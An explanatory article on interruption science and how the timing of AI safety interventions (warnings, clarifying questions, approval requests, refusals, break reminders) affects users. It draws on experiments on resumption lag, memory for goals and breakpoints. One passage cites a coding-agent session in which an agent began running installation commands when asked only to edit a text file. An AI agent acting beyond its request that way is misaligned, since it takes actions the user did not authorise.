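# Interruption science and the timing of safety interventions in interactive AI

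## What is an interruption in a session with an AI?

Interruption science is the study of what happens when people stop partway through one task to deal with another and then try to go back. It draws on psychology and human–computer interaction, and its aim is to reduce the delay, mistakes and stress that interruptions cause. Most of its evidence comes from offices, cockpits, hospitals and laboratory games. Chatbots now interrupt people too, as do AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for users. They often interrupt for safety reasons, to warn users, ask what they meant, request permission, refuse, or suggest a rest.

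*Interruption science as a research field* (Stangl and Riedl, 2023) traces research on interruptions to the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his students in the 1920s. Bluma Zeigarnik found that people recalled interrupted tasks more often than uninterrupted ones, and Maria Ovsiankina found that they tended to resume unfinished tasks. Later studies of Zeigarnik's effect gave mixed results. Aviation made the subject urgent. McFarlane's *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (2002) describes how an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest crew's preflight checklist at Detroit with new taxi instructions. The crew never returned to the checklist, took off with the flaps set wrong, and crashed. Computer scientists began studying the timing of interruptions when software started sending its own alerts. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits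 Eric Horvitz with an early formulation, in which a system weighs the importance of a message and the harm of delaying it against the disruption to someone whose attention it can only infer.

### One session, six places to break in

At nine o'clock a finance manager asks an agent to build the quarterly sales report from the company's database and email it to the board. The agent could ask whether "sales" should include returned goods before it starts any work. If it drafts an outline first, it could ask between turns, after finishing the outline and before she replies. While she types comments on the outline, a panel could open over the text box to warn her that the file she has just attached contains customers' names. After she sends the comments, the agent begins querying the database and she turns to next year's budget. A notification could then pull her away from that work. At 9:40 the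 report is ready. The agent could stop for approval before emailing it, because the email can't be unsent, or it could send the report and mention afterwards that the figures for one region failed to load.

The primary task is the work the person was doing when the interruption came and means to return to. While the manager types her comments, the primary task is the quarterly report. Once she has moved on to the budget, the budget is the primary task, even though the agent's question concerns the report. Anyone who delegates work and then does something else is in this position. McFarlane and Latorella (2002) anticipated this in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, writing that an agent working in the background cannot communicate with its user without first interrupting whatever the user has gone on to do.

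In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company. Eleven said they switched to other work while an agent ran, and ten said they often watched it for mistakes. They could not plan around the wait, because a job might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", as one of them put it. An agent may finish, stall or need input at any moment, so a user who switches to other work still has to keep track of it. The user's attention is probably split before any notification arrives, which most laboratory studies of interruption do not allow for.

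The most common definition in the field comes from Deborah Boehm-Davis and Roger Remington (2009), who described an interruption as "the suspension of one stream of work prior to completion", with the intention of returning to finish it. Couffe and Michael (2017), in *Failures Due to Interruptions or Distractions*, add that an event must introduce the new task, and that this event may come from inside the person. If a manager stops working on the budget to check whether the agent has finished, she has interrupted herself. They also distinguish interruptions from distractions, which draw attention away for a moment without the person engaging with a second task. If the manager glances at the warning about customers' names and keeps typing, the warning has only distracted her.

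Research on agents also uses "interruption" for the reverse case, in which the user interrupts the agent. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), the user does this by sending a new message while the agent is partway through a task on the web. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes both kinds. In one example, an agent paused to confirm which workflow its user preferred. In another, a user cut an agent off because it had started running installation commands when the request was to edit a text file. From here on, "interruption" means an interruption of the person's work, as it does in interruption science.

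### The timeline of an interruption

In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) divided an interruption into stages that researchers still use. Say the agent's notification appears at 9:14:00, while the manager is entering travel costs in the budget. She finishes the row and opens the message at 9:14:20. The interruption lag is the time between the signal that an interruption is coming and the start of the interrupting task, here 20 seconds. She answers the question by 9:15:20, looks back at the spreadsheet, works out where she was, and types the next figure at 9:15:45. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interruption and her first action back on the budget, here 25 seconds.

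A log of the agent's activity would record that a question took a minute to answer, but not the resumption lag. That lag matters because a returning person has to recover what they were doing and what they were about to do. According to the memory-for-goals theory, a suspended goal fades while attention is elsewhere. The interruption lag gives people a chance to prepare, but a dialog box that takes over the screen reduces that lag to zero. In the experiment by Trafton and colleagues, people with eight seconds' warning resumed faster than people with none.

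The manager used her interruption lag to finish a row. Trafton and Monk report in *Task Interruptions* that people observed at work sometimes did the same, trying to complete a subtask before turning to whoever had interrupted them. The end of the row is a breakpoint, a boundary between two steps of a task. It is a fine breakpoint because the steps are small, whereas the end of the whole travel section would be a coarse one. Experimenters have tended to find interruptions least disruptive at breakpoints.

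Almost all measurements of these lags come from people using ordinary software. There may be none for spoken conversation with an AI. *Souffleur* (2026), which presents a display to help people pick up a voice conversation where they left off, reports no known study that has measured how people resume one.

### Five interventions

A safety intervention is a warning, clarifying question, approval request, refusal or break reminder meant to prevent harm or error. The five differ in what the user must do and what can happen to the work afterwards.

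| Intervention | Example from the session | What the user has to do | Can the work continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The attached file contains customers' names | Notice it, judge it, perhaps change course | Yes, even if she disregards it |
| Clarifying question | Should "sales" include returned goods? | Supply a missing fact or preference | Yes, after an answer, or on the agent's guess |
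| Approval request | Send this version to the board? | Check the work and decide | The agent's next action waits; her other work need not |
| Refusal | The agent will not backdate an invoice to lift the quarter's total | Accept it, change the request or go elsewhere | Perhaps not |
| Break reminder | Two hours have passed; time for a pause? | Decide whether to stop | Yes, at once or after the rest |

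Clarifying questions and approval requests look alike, since both often appear as a sentence with buttons under it, but they take different kinds of effort to answer. The manager can say whether returns count as sales without looking at anything, whereas she has to read the report to approve the email properly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says an agent should ask for clarification when it is unsure what the user wants, and should get approval before any irreversible action, such as deleting files, sending emails or buying things. By that rule, even an agent that is sure what the user wants has to get approval before it emails the board.

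A refusal only partly fits the definition. If the manager drops the backdated invoice and carries on with the report, the refusal suspended her work and she resumed it. If the invoice was the whole job, she has nothing to resume, so there is no resumption lag to measure. A rival definition, which Stangl and Riedl take from a synthesis of 247 publications, requires only that an ongoing task stops and that the stop is unexpected. It would include every unexpected refusal but exclude a break reminder that the manager has set for every second hour, because she knows it is coming. Boehm-Davis and Remington's definition is more useful for studying timing, because much of the known disruption occurs when people return to a task. The disruption from a refusal that ends the task has to be measured differently, for instance by how much work was already done when the refusal came.

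A break reminder and the break it suggests are separate events. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* distinguishes a rest break from an interruption, which it describes as a stop that the person neither wanted nor expected at that point. The pop-up suggesting a pause is an interruption in that sense. If the manager then chooses to spend ten minutes away from her desk, that time is rest, and it may do her good even if the pop-up made her lose track of a sentence.

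### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

Designers have to decide who controls when a system raises something with its user. McFarlane distinguished four methods for this and already had software agents in mind. In his example, an operator steered a drone while eight agents searched for information that might affect the drone's mission.

In an immediate interruption, the system breaks in as soon as it has a message, and the person must deal with it then. For example, the agent's request to email the board opens over the budget and blocks it until the manager clicks. In a negotiated interruption, the system signals that it has a message, and the person decides when, or whether, to respond. A small badge at the edge of the screen might signal the same request. *Calm Agent* (2026) recommends something close to a mixture of the two, in which questions that can wait remain unobtrusive but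 easy to reach, and urgent decisions get a stronger signal.

A mediated interruption goes through a go-between, such as software that watches what the manager is doing, holds the agent's question while she types, and releases it when she pauses. McFarlane pointed out that someone then has to supervise the mediator. In a scheduled interruption, the system holds everything until a time arranged in advance. The agent could save up its questions and ask them all on the hour, and a break reminder that runs off a clock is also scheduled. *Calm Agent* notes that batching may delay an urgent decision.

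### Heeding, errors and cost

Heeding, disregard and errors show whether an intervention came at a good moment. Heeding means doing what the intervention recommends, as when the manager removes the customers' names, and disregard means not doing it. Errors include mistakes in the primary task and in the response to the intervention, such as approving a report with a region missing. The Detroit crew made a sequence error, which means repeating or skipping a step after losing one's place. Experiments that measure only errors can miss many of the effects of interruptions because, according to Couffe and Michael, accuracy seems less sensitive to interruptions than speed does.

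Cost covers the time, effort and work that an interruption uses up. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a mathematical model with separate penalties for notifying a person, for the time the person spends answering, and for every period in which a task stays unfinished. The notification penalty applies even if the agent withdraws its question before anyone answers. Because that penalty is fixed for each task, the model treats a question asked mid-sentence as no more costly than one asked at a breakpoint. Counting questions is an even cruder measure. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget of user attention for each task and adds a measure of burden beyond the number of questions asked.

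Changing the timing of an interruption can improve one outcome and worsen another, as McFarlane showed by comparing his four methods. Thirty-six people played a game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch figures jumping from a building. In each four-and-a-half-minute round, 80 small matching puzzles also came up. Each puzzle hid the game, which kept running. In the immediate condition, puzzles appeared at once. In the negotiated condition, a brief flash announced each puzzle and the player chose when to open it. The mediated condition generally held puzzles back until few figures were in the air, and the scheduled condition released them every 25 seconds.

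Players caught the most figures when they could negotiate interruptions, but they started the puzzles late and left more of them undone. When interrupted immediately, they did the puzzles promptly but gave more wrong answers and caught fewer figures. With scheduled interruptions, they switched tasks least often and had the worst game scores. In McFarlane's example, one player caught 80 of 118 figures without puzzles, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 each with immediate and mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones.

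The experiment did not involve AI users, and its game could not be paused, whereas work on a budget spreadsheet can be. The scheduled method in particular probably looks worse here than it would in an office. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people heed advice, because the puzzles gave none. Its closest measure of disregard is the number of puzzles left undone. Not everyone liked being in control. Seventeen of the 36 players preferred the negotiated version, but nine ranked it third or last.

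The conflict between promptness and accuracy plausibly still applies to the finance manager. If the approval request opens over her budget spreadsheet at 9:40, she will answer it quickly, perhaps by clicking yes just to get back to work. If it shows only as a notification badge until she opens it, she may read the report properly and notice the missing region, but the board may not get the report until after lunch.

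## What does an interruption cost the person?

The finance manager needed 25 seconds to find her place in the budget after answering a one-minute question. Delays in the laboratory are usually shorter, often only a second or two. But people who resume quickly sometimes start at the wrong step, and people who keep up their pace may be under more strain, so the resumption lag measures only part of an interruption's effect. The experiments that measured these effects used puzzles, simulated machines and office email, and none involved an AI system.

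### How a suspended goal fades and returns

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, proposed a model of how people keep track of what they mean to do, and several later experiments on interruption tested it. A goal in this model is a mental representation of an intention, and it can be as small as "enter the April train fares next". Altmann and Trafton argued that goals are ordinary memories, which people forget as they forget other things. Earlier theories often assumed that the mind stores goals in a stack, as a computer program might, so that finishing the newest goal brings back the one beneath it intact.

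In the model, each goal has an activation, a number for how readily it comes to mind. When someone wonders what she was doing, she gets whichever goal is most active at that instant. Activation depends on how often she has thought of the goal and how long ago she formed it:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the goal's activation, n is the number of times she has brought it to mind, T is its age in seconds, and ln is the natural logarithm.

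When she forms a goal, she concentrates on it for a moment, and n climbs quickly because the model allows one retrieval every tenth of a second. Once she starts the work, n almost stops rising while T keeps growing, so activation falls. An interruption then brings newer goals that compete with the old one. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competitor the interference level. She can slow the old goal's decline by rehearsing it during the interruption, which raises n, but to raise its activation back above the interference level she also needs a cue that reminds her of it.

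Suppose the manager spends a second and a half memorizing the next budget entry, retrieving it 15 times (n = 15). The agent's question then appears, and she does not think about the budget while she answers it. Suppose also that answering involves its own goals, and that when she returns to the budget, the latest of these goals is three seconds old and has also been retrieved 15 times.

| Moment | Age of the budget goal | Activation of the budget goal | Activation of the newest competitor |
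|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the question | 1.5 s | 2.51 | none |
| After a 3-second interruption | 4.5 s | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| After a 30-second interruption | 31.5 s | 0.98 | 2.16 |

After a three-second interruption, the budget goal is slightly weaker than the goal that displaced it, and after thirty seconds it is much weaker. If she had thought of the budget entry ten times during the longer interruption, its activation would rise to 1.49, which is still too low. Activation also fluctuates at random in the model, so she might recover the right goal by chance, but this is much less likely after thirty seconds than after three.

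A cue can be the half-filled row, the position of the cursor, or a thought that usually leads to the next step. Attending to the cue adds activation to the goal only if she attended to both together before the interruption. An arrow that appears on the screen afterwards has no link to anything in her memory. Altmann and Trafton regard the interruption lag as a critical period because it is her last chance to form the link.

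The model also explains why people photocopy a document and leave the original in the machine. The main goal of getting copies cues the steps that belong to it. Once people have the copies, they stop thinking about that goal, so it no longer cues the last step of removing the original.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs and must keep setting goals aside to deal with smaller ones. They estimated that a new goal arose about every seven seconds. At that rate, one to two seconds of concentration per goal should work best, because less would let the goal fade too soon and more would make it interfere with later goals. Players took 2.4 seconds per goal when planning, which is enough time to concentrate that long and work out the next goal. This matches the prediction only loosely, and the puzzle does not test interruptions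 from outside the task. The equation is also a simplification, which Trafton and colleagues consider reasonable for periods of up to a few tens of seconds. They suggest that a fuller version may do better for longer periods. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extended the model to remembering to do something later.

### Longer and harder interruptions

If goals fade in this way, the resumption lag should grow quickly over the first seconds of an interruption and then level off. Gillie and Broadbent (1989) found that neither a 30-second interruption nor a 2.75-minute one harmed later performance. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) suspected that both interruptions were long enough to fall on the flat part of the curve, and that measures of overall performance were too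 crude to show a delay at the moment of return. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) had found some support for this. People they interrupted during a puzzle took longer to retrieve a goal the longer it had been suspended.

Monk and colleagues had twelve students program a simulated video recorder by clicking its buttons. Every few seconds the recorder vanished, and the student had to use the mouse to follow a moving aeroplane symbol on the other side of the screen for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. The students took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their first click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between uninterrupted clicks. An interruption therefore added about 0.6 seconds on average, on top of its own length.

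A second experiment lengthened the interruptions to as much as 58 seconds. A logarithmic curve closely fitted the average lags, rising from about 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption to 1.80 seconds after a 58-second one. The curve began to flatten somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. Students also made more mistakes after longer interruptions, resuming with an action that broke their usual sequence 2% of the time after 3 seconds and 10% of the time after 38 or 58 seconds.

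The third experiment varied what filled the interruption. Of 36 students, some looked at a blank screen, some followed the aeroplane, and others heard a stream of letters and judged whether each came earlier or later in the alphabet than the one before. The average lags were 1.32 seconds for the blank screen, 1.61 for the aeroplane and 1.79 for the letters. Each extra second of interruption added about 39 milliseconds to the lag when students judged letters and about 11 when they looked at a blank screen, probably because the letter task left almost no room for rehearsal. Since the lag grew even with a blank screen, rehearsal seems to slow forgetting without stopping it. Monk and colleagues accept that competition from other goals may also contribute.

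These delays are small, perhaps partly because the software put the cursor back where the student had left it and kept the recorder's buttons in the same state. Trafton and colleagues removed that kind of help in their experiment on advance warning. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned tank missions, and a radar task interrupted them for about 30 seconds at a time. When the planning screen returned, the cursor was always in the top left corner and no window was active. Some of the employees received an eight-second warning, which cut the resumption lag by about four seconds in the first of three sessions.

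Participants talked aloud as they worked, so the experimenters could hear how they used the warning. People who received it prepared for an average of 13.5 out of 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for those who didn't. They mostly prepared by deciding what to do next, as when one participant resolved to reduce a tank's load of munitions after the interruption. They less often recalled what they had just been doing. In 79% of cases they referred to something visible on the screen, which fits the model's emphasis on cues.

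From the second session onwards, the warning made no reliable difference, because people without one had learned to resume faster. But with only eight or nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit. The warning also took more time than it saved, since the software froze the keyboard and mouse for the full eight seconds. Trafton and colleagues argue from the model that one or two seconds should work equally well, but they did not test this. They also advise keeping the warning simple, because a countdown timer they used in pilot runs seemed to hold people's attention and distract them from preparing.

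### Losing one's place in three seconds

A person who resumes without delay may still resume in the wrong place. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested how short an interruption could be and still have this effect. They gave 300 students a task built around the word UNRAVEL, in which each letter stood for a different question about a pair of characters on the screen. Students reported whether a character was underlined or in italics at U, whether the letter in the pair was near to or far from the start of the alphabet at N, and whether a character was red or yellow at R. After L, they went back to U. They knew the order because they could spell the word, but nothing on the screen showed which step they had reached, and every display contained an answer to all seven questions.

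About every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type characters into it. Typing two letters took 2.8 seconds on average, and typing four characters took 4.4. On the first step after the shorter interruption, students made sequence errors 4.3% of the time, compared with 2.0% on later steps. After the longer one, the rate was 5.8%, compared with 1.8%. That is about one extra sequence error for every 43 shorter interruptions, or every 25 longer ones. The effect was gone by the second step after an interruption. Different students took part in the two experiments, so the doubling and tripling of the error rate are only a rough measure of what the extra 1.6 seconds did.

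Students made no more errors of other kinds just after an interruption, and when they picked the right step, they answered its question as accurately as at other times. If typing the letters had dulled their general attention, these errors should have become more common too. The interruption seems to have damaged only their memory of where they were in the task.

An ordinary step took 2.8 seconds, as long as the shorter interruption, but students lost their place less often after an ordinary step, so fading alone cannot explain the effect of interruptions. Altmann and colleagues suggest that while a person attends to one step, activation spreads from it to the next. Typing the letters would shift attention elsewhere and stop that spread, so the next step would fade while the other steps stayed active from recent use.

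This account may also explain why the students hardly slowed down. When many steps are active, one comes to mind promptly, whether or not it is the right one. Students took 3.04 seconds over the first step after a longer interruption, compared with 2.73 for later steps, and showed no delay after a shorter one. Couffe and Michael's generalisation that interruptions affect speed more than accuracy therefore fails for this task. The UNRAVEL screen showed nothing that could help students work out where they had been. Altmann and colleagues point out that many earlier experiments used richer displays, which may have let people spend time working this out.

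The kind of mistake also changed. When uninterrupted, students skipped a step more often than they repeated the one they had just done. After the 4.4-second interruptions, they were more likely to repeat it. The equivalent in a budget would be entering the same cost twice.

### Faster work, more strain

In one experiment, by contrast, interruptions appeared to speed people up. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, most of them German university students, play a human resources manager and answer 12 emails in each of three rounds. In two of the rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by telephone or instant message. The supervisor's questions concerned human resources in one of these rounds, and in the other they were on unrelated subjects, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party of 240.

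| Average result | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the emails (minutes) | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress, from 1 to 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The times exclude the minutes spent answering the supervisor, so participants may not have finished any sooner overall. Some of the reduction in time came from writing shorter emails. When the questions were related to the work, emails were about 7% shorter and the time fell by 11%. The errors counted were mostly spelling and typing mistakes, and the count would have missed answers that were correct but less helpful. Interrupted participants also reported more time pressure and effort.

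These findings are compatible with the resumption lags that other researchers measured. Mark and colleagues suggest that people may well lose time just after each interruption and then make it up by hurrying, though they did not measure working speed in that detail. Monk and colleagues did, and their figures are consistent with this explanation. In their first experiment, students were slow on the first click after an interruption but quick on the rest, which came 0.51 seconds apart, compared with 0.95 seconds in trials without interruptions. It is unclear whether office workers could keep up such a pace all day, because the email rounds lasted only about 20 minutes each.

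### Where the 23 minutes come from

Popular accounts put the time lost to an interruption far higher. Teknion, an office furniture company, claims in an article that emails and chats take a person "off track an average of 23 minutes per distraction", and cites *The Cost of Interrupted Work*. That paper contains no such finding. Its closest number is 22.8 minutes, the time participants took to answer a whole batch of emails without interruption.

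The figure comes from a different study, which Mark (2008) describes in *The Challenges of Multitasking*. Mark's team observed 36 office workers for about three days each and timed everything they did to the second. The researchers grouped these activities into "working spheres", which are roughly projects. On the same day, the workers resumed 81.9% of the work they had broken off, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. In the meantime, they had worked in an average of 1.92 other working spheres.

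The 23 minutes are therefore the whole time between leaving a task and returning to it, and people probably spent most of it on other work. A stretch in one working sphere lasted about ten and a half minutes on average, so two stretches would fill about 21 of the 23 minutes. The resumption lag is only the last part of this time. The figure also includes interruptions that people started themselves, which made up about 44% of the total.

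Mark gave much the same explanation in an interview with Gallup, adding that the tasks in between make it harder to reorient. The workers told the researchers that reorienting took a lot of effort, but the 23-minute figure does not measure that effort.

A similar number was circulating by 2005. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) published observations of 24 information workers in *No Task Left Behind?*. That October, Poynter (2005), a journalism institute, quoted an article about Mark's research which reported that workers took 25 minutes on average "to return to that task". This wording was fair, but people later mistook the time before returning to a task for the time needed to concentrate on it again.

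### Flow

People often cite the 23 minutes as the time it takes to get back into flow. Flow is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a challenging activity, when concentration feels effortless and people lose track of time. It is different from knowing one's place in a task, because a student could do the UNRAVEL steps without a mistake while bored.

Few studies seem to have directly measured how interruptions affect flow. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper that Robert Marsh co-wrote, reported that interruptions made tasks take longer but had no effect on stress, pressure or flow. Its findings on stress and time both conflict with those from Mark and colleagues' experiment. The lack of an effect on flow is hard to interpret because people who aren't absorbed in an experimental task have no flow to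 lose.

The other experiments recorded clicks, errors and ratings of strain, but not how absorbed people were. Breaking an hour of absorbed writing could well disrupt people more than any resumption lag would show. Any estimate of how many minutes it takes to get back into flow is a guess until researchers record how absorbed people were before an interruption and how long they took to become equally absorbed afterwards.

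### A prompt that lasts a few seconds

The memory-for-goals model makes predictions about AI prompts, although the experiments above did not test them on AI users. Suppose a warning opens while the manager is entering travel costs, and she needs three seconds to read and dismiss it. Her memory of the next step has barely had time to fade, but the warning has taken her attention off it. The model therefore predicts that she will start again almost at once, with a slightly higher risk of starting in the wrong place.

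If the warning leaves her spreadsheet visible, she can glance at it to remind herself what comes next. This should make little difference when the interruption lasts three seconds. It should matter more when a prompt takes half a minute to answer or needs thought, as an approval request does, because a goal she can't rehearse has longer to fade.

A panel that covers the spreadsheet prevents those glances, but it may do little harm if the work comes back exactly as she left it, with the cursor in the same cell and the same rows on the screen. In the model, a cue has to be present before the interruption and when she returns, but not in between. By the same reasoning, a prompt that covers nothing can still do harm if her work changes while she is answering. The cues she had linked to her next step may disappear when a chat window scrolls to the newest message or an assistant rewrites the paragraph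 she was editing.

A second or two of notice before a panel covers the screen would let her memorize that step. The benefit might shrink with practice, as it did in the experiment by Trafton and colleagues.

Keeping the work in view helps only if the work shows how far she has got. Filled rows show which costs she has entered, so after a prompt she can look and carry on from there. But if she was checking each month's total against a second spreadsheet, neither spreadsheet shows that she had just finished April. She is then in much the same position as the students with UNRAVEL, and may check April again or skip May without noticing.

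## At which moments does an interruption do least harm?

While the finance manager is comparing April's totals, she has to remember a figure that neither spreadsheet marks. Once she has checked the last month and closed the second spreadsheet, she has almost nothing to remember, so the same ten-second prompt should do less harm then than while she was comparing April's totals. According to the breakpoint hypothesis, mental workload, meaning how much of a person's attention and memory a task is using, falls between steps, so an interruption there makes the person forget less.

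Miyata and Norman suggested in 1986 that interruptions do less harm between tasks, when people have freed up mental resources from one task and not yet committed them to the next. *The Role of WM in Event Segmentation* (2026) describes one way those resources could be freed. Details build up in working memory, the small store of what a person has in mind, and reaching a boundary between events clears them out. Psychologists have not settled whether this is what happens.

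### Between tasks or in the middle of them

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested the hypothesis by varying only the timing of the interruptions. Fifty people each did 18 short computer tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, counting words in a table or filling in a registration form. Twelve times, a window covered their work, and they had to choose a title for a news summary or decide whether to trade some shares. The window opened about halfway through a task for half of the participants and just after they had finished one for the other half.

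People interrupted in the middle of a task made about two errors in every ten tasks, compared with one for people interrupted between tasks. They also found the interruptions between 31% and 106% more annoying, depending on the task. Their anxiety, measured on a scale from 20 to 80, rose by 11.7 points over the session, compared with 6.3 points for the other group.

The effect on speed is less certain. People interrupted in the middle of a task took 3% longer on registration forms and 27% longer on counting than on similar tasks without an interruption. But the two groups did not differ detectably in overall time on the tasks, perhaps because some people work much faster than others.

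Unexpectedly, people in the mid-task group made about as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these participants were holding some attention in reserve for the next interruption. If so, an assistant that often interrupts at bad moments could cause mistakes even when it is not interrupting.

People's minds did not clear as soon as they finished a task. Even participants interrupted between tasks were more annoyed when they had just done a hard task, and one participant said they wanted a break first. Bailey and Konstan think a short delay after each task might have helped.

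### Breakpoints inside a task

The end of a task is easy to identify, but a longer task also has breakpoints within it. To find these, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, had 25 people watch recordings of someone editing a document, summarising a video clip and finding a publication on the web. The viewers noted the boundaries between large steps and then between small ones, and agreed with one another 60% to 80% of the time.

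Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments for an interruption would fall between steps that most observers recognised, such as after copying a citation and before saving it. They expected the worst moments to fall during steps that observers divided differently, such as searching through a page of publications. Sixteen other people then did the tasks. An experimenter watched their screens remotely and filled the display with a news story at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment or a random one. Each person also did some tasks without interruption.

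The paper's introduction says annoyance was 56% lower at the best moments than at the worst, but its results section describes a 56% rise from best to worst, which would make the reduction about 36%. Either way, people interrupted at the best moments were less annoyed, felt less frustration and time pressure, and thought the software had shown more respect for their work.

Better timing improved how people felt, but it made no detectable difference to how quickly they resumed or how long they took to finish the tasks. The software recorded events only to the nearest second, so small differences in resumption lag may have gone undetected. At the predicted worst moment in the video task, the news story covered the clip while it was playing, so people may have been annoyed at missing part of it as well as at losing their train of thought.

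### Measuring workload from the pupils

None of this shows that workload falls at breakpoints. Bailey and Iqbal (2008), in *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload during Execution of Goal-Directed Tasks*, tested for the fall directly by measuring pupil size, which increases slightly with mental effort. Twenty-four people wore eye trackers. Half of them edited a document and planned routes, and the other half sorted emails into folders. To plan a route, people looked up distances and fares on a map, memorised them, typed them into a table and added them up. They did this for two routes, then chose the shorter and the cheaper.

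Workload fell when people completed a large part of a task, such as a whole route, but barely changed between small steps. During the parts of route planning that required thought, people's pupils were on average 12.0% wider than when they looked at a blank screen, compared with 11.7% wider at the boundaries between parts. Bailey and Iqbal could detect a drop in workload at boundaries only when they left out the smallest ones. Boundaries lasted about half a second on average, and even those between the largest parts of the route-planning and editing tasks lasted only about a second.

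Iqbal and Bailey (2005) had earlier used pupil measurements of this kind to decide when to interrupt twelve people, in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*. They treated the boundaries with the lowest workload as the best moments and those with the highest as the worst. In route planning, the best moment was between completing both routes and choosing one, and the worst was between recalling a figure and typing it.

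| Moment of interruption | Resumption lag | Annoyance, from 0 to 5 | Respect for the task, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-workload boundary | 2.06 s | 1.69 | 3.02 |
| Random moment | 5.66 s | 2.35 | 2.17 |
| Highest-workload boundary | 6.69 s | 2.07 | 1.85 |

This time the resumption lags did differ, while the differences in annoyance could be due to chance. The results of the two experiments may differ because the researchers measured the lag differently. Adamczyk and Bailey stopped timing when people brought their work window back to the front. Iqbal and Bailey kept timing until the first keystroke or mouse movement that advanced the task, so their measure included the time people spent working out what to do.

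### Why "interrupt between steps" is too simple

One of the worst moments to interrupt people was after they had recalled a fare but before they had typed it. That moment falls between steps, so a designer who follows the rule "interrupt between steps" could choose a moment no better than a random one.

Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, tried to predict from theory which boundaries between steps would be worst for an interruption. They tested 48 psychology students and analysed the results of 42. In each round, the students made six quick judgements about digits in a fixed order, such as whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was above or below five. In some rounds, they also had to sort letters into vowels and consonants for two or four seconds before step 2, 3 or 4.

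Hirsch and colleagues expected the students to treat the six steps as two groups of three, so an interruption before step 4 would fall between the groups and disrupt the students least. They expected interruptions before step 3 to be especially disruptive in sequences where that step repeated the judgement from step 1. Earlier research suggests that people suppress a task when they leave it and need extra effort to return to it soon afterwards.

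As predicted, interruptions before step 3 slowed the next judgement most, by 639 milliseconds, compared with 515 before step 4 and 485 before step 2. But this happened whether or not step 3 repeated an earlier judgement, so the experiment did not confirm the predicted cause. The delays for steps 2 and 4 did not differ reliably, so step 4 was not the least disruptive place to interrupt.

The students' normal pace may explain part of the pattern. Without interruptions, they took 1,199 milliseconds over step 3 and 1,378 over step 4, where they were probably preparing for the next group. Adding the delay from an interruption brings these times to about 1,840 and 1,890 milliseconds, so the students were about equally slow at both steps after an interruption. An interruption before step 3 stopped them while they were working quickly, but they would have slowed down at step 4 anyway.

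A better rule might be to interrupt when someone has finished a sizeable piece of work, has nothing to carry over to the next piece, and has not yet begun planning it. For the finance manager, that moment comes after she has entered all the travel costs. Interrupting her between reading a fare on a receipt and typing it into the budget would be a poor choice, even though that gap is a fine-grained breakpoint.

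### Assistants that speak first

Some AI programming assistants are proactive, meaning they offer help before anyone asks, so their designers have to choose when to offer it. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Codellaborator, which was built using GPT-4 and whose timing was based partly on research into interruptions. After each of the actions below, the model looked at the code and decided whether to comment.

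| What the programmer did | When the assistant could step in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped typing and moving the cursor | After 30 seconds, or longer if the programmer had ignored it before | Programmers were often thinking and preferred to ask for help themselves |
| Finished a block of code | At once | Programmers ignored about half of the messages, many of which only acknowledged the work |
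| Ran the program | At once | Programmers engaged with 66.7% of the messages |
| Pasted several lines of code | At once | Programmers engaged with 73.1% |
| Wrote a comment and started a new line | At once | Programmers engaged with 69.2%, but some had only been writing notes to themselves |
| Kept some code selected | After 15 seconds, or longer if the programmer had ignored it before | Some programmers selected code out of habit, to focus on it |

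Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, using a different version of the assistant each time. One version mostly waited for requests. Another followed the timing rules but gave no visible sign of what it was doing. The full version followed the same rules and showed the assistant's cursor, a note of its current activity and conversations attached to particular lines of code.

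The students rated how disruptive each version was on a scale from 1 to 7. The version that waited for requests averaged 1.56, the proactive version without visible activity 4.61, and the full version 3.78. The difference between the two proactive versions could be due to chance. In those two versions, the assistant stepped in 398 times. Students engaged with it 212 times and ignored or missed it 138 times. The other 48 times, they stopped to look and found the message unhelpful and disruptive.

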